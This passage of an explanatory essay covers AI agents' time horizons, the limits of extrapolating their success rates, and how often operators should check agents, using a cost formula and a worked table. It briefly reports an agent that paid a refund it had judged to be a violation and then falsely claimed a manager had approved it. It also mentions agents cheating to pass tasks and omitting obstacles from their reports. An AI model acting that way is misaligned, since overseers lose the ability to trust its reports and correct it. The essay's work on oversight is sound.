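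Success rates can drop just as abruptly. On the hidden-chain task that Mittal used, Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links. If there were 15 runs at each length, as the published figures suggest, the lower 95% confidence limit on its success with four links was 82%. If its accuracy per step stayed constant, that limit would imply 45% success with sixteen links, but the model completed only 13% of those chains. The model is old, but its results show that even a cautious bound can overestimate success on longer tasks when it is combined with an untested assumption about them.

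Extrapolating to higher reliability has the same problem. A 50% time horizon is little use to an operator who needs a job to succeed 99% of the time. Ord pointed out in February that METR's data hardly constrain the 99% horizon. METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, yet the 99% horizon is twenty times as long on METR's curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a Weibull with κ = 0.6 puts the 99% horizon at about three seconds, and twenty times that is about one minute. Ord mainly concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons, though he slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance.

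METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in fifty is impossible because of a fault, a perfect agent will score only 98%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but its current length can't be inferred from that growth rate.

Human working time is also an uneven scale for extrapolation. Because of the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found, extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

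### What a time horizon leaves out

METR published its newest horizons on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the leading models' horizon is about one working week and has been doubling every 3.6 months. The update adds much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

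Earlier task sets couldn't measure such long horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks.

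Errors in estimates of how long the tasks take people add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it is more certain than the horizons themselves.

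Even an exact 50% horizon wouldn't give an agent's chance of success on a particular job. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who has watched an agent do the same kind of job several times can estimate its chances better from those runs than from the horizon.

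Stricter standards of success shorten the horizon considerably. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. An operator who runs the same job every night needs the agent to succeed repeatedly. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about 17 hours under this stricter standard.

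METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

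In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of AI capabilities, not from METR's tests of the same models, and because real requests may include some that nobody could complete. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a one-week horizon applies to a job unlike METR's tasks.

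Even so, agents now often complete tasks that no model could complete two years ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To do this, agents must either rarely lose track of the state or notice and repair most of their mistakes.

Recovery, however, improves the success rate without reducing the number of violations. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities in a job to move a locked file and does so in 1% of them, or ten times. If it has a 95% chance of putting each file back, it has a 60% chance of finishing with every locked file where it belongs. A benchmark that checks only the final state would score it at 60%, even though it broke the rule ten times in each successful run.

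METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated to pass, and rescore them. But the horizon measures whether agents complete tasks, so a run in which the agent ignored some other rule and still met the success criteria can count as a success. The 50% figure could therefore go up while the violation rate stays the same or rises.

### How often to check

The operator can have someone check the agent at intervals instead of watching it all night or not at all. Frequent checks limit the damage but take up a reviewer's time.

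Let h be the chance per step that the agent lapses, meaning that it loses the rule or the state and stays wrong until someone corrects it. Each step after a lapse does damage worth d, and each check costs c. If a reviewer checks every m steps, a lapse lasts half an interval on average, or m/2 steps. The expected cost per step is then about

c/m + h × d × m/2

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, at

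m = √(2c / (h × d))

With a check costing $10, damage of $1 per step and a hazard of 0.1%, the best interval is 141 steps. These are the expected costs of a 1,000-step job, including a check at the end:

| Check every | Review cost | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | $200 | $25 | $225 |
| 100 steps | $100 | $49 | $149 |
| 125 steps | $80 | $60 | $140 |
| 200 steps | $50 | $94 | $144 |
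| 500 steps | $20 | $214 | $234 |
| 1,000 steps | $10 | $368 | $378 |

The operator needs a rough estimate of the hazard but not an exact one, because any interval between 100 and 200 steps has nearly the same overhead. After only 300 clean steps, the operator can't rule out a hazard of 1%, for which the best interval is 45 steps. After 3,000 clean steps, the upper bound on the hazard falls to 0.1% and the interval can grow to 141 steps, so ten times as much testing allows an interval about three times as long.

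The calculation changes if the hazard rises during the job. Whether it does is still an open question, as the dispute over METR's data showed. Suppose the hazard climbs steadily from zero to 0.2% over the 1,000 steps, so that the average is still 0.1%. The best interval between checks is then about 200 steps a quarter of the way through the job and 115 steps three-quarters of the way through, so checks should become more frequent as the job goes on. If the hazard falls instead, the reviewer should concentrate on the beginning.

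Restarting the agent at each check also reduces the expected damage if the hazard rises during a session, but not if it is constant. With a rising hazard and four evenly spaced checks, the expected damage is about $100 if the reviewer only corrects what has gone wrong, and about $20 if each check also starts a fresh session that resets the hazard to zero.

The formula applies to damage that builds up until someone stops it. An email containing confidential plans does its harm when the agent sends it, and a check ten steps later only prevents the next one. Actions like this need approval beforehand, however low the measured violation rate is.

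### Lapses that nobody notices

In the example so far, the reviewer catches every lapse at the next check. If each check catches only half of them, a lapse lasts three times as long on average, and the best interval between checks falls from 141 steps to 82.

Lapses are easy to miss because an agent can lose a rule long before it has a chance to break it. Suppose a summary at step 200 omits the ban on moving locked files, and the next locked file comes up at step 600. For those 400 steps, the agent lists folders and moves unlocked files correctly. A reviewer who reads the log at step 400 will find no violation because the agent hasn't yet come across another locked file. To find the lapse, the reviewer would have to inspect the summary or ask a copy of the agent which rules apply.

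An agent may keep supplying required items while it breaks prohibitions, so a report that ends with the correct tag is poor evidence that the agent still respects the locks.

Operators often rely on the agent's own account, but that account can be wrong or incomplete. One agent in the precedent study paid a refund it had judged to be a violation, then reported that a manager had approved it. An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

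When an agent leaves obstacles out of its reports, the number of reported problems becomes a poor measure of how well a job went, though leaving out an obstacle isn't the same as breaking a rule. Suppose two agents each meet 20 obstacles in a week, and one reports 18 while the other reports 10. Anyone who counts reported problems will think the second agent had the smoother week.

Missed violations weaken the 3/n bound in a simple way. If reviewers or reports reveal only a share s of the violations, a test with none on record gives an upper bound of

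3 / (s × n)

With s = 0.5, the 300 clean opportunities from the start of this section give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%, so tonight's job could have 20 violations.

The operator can estimate s for the agent's reports by planting obstacles. For example, they can remove a file the agent needs in each of 50 trial jobs and count how many closing reports mention the missing file. If all 50 do, the agent could still be leaving as many as 6% of such obstacles out of its reports.
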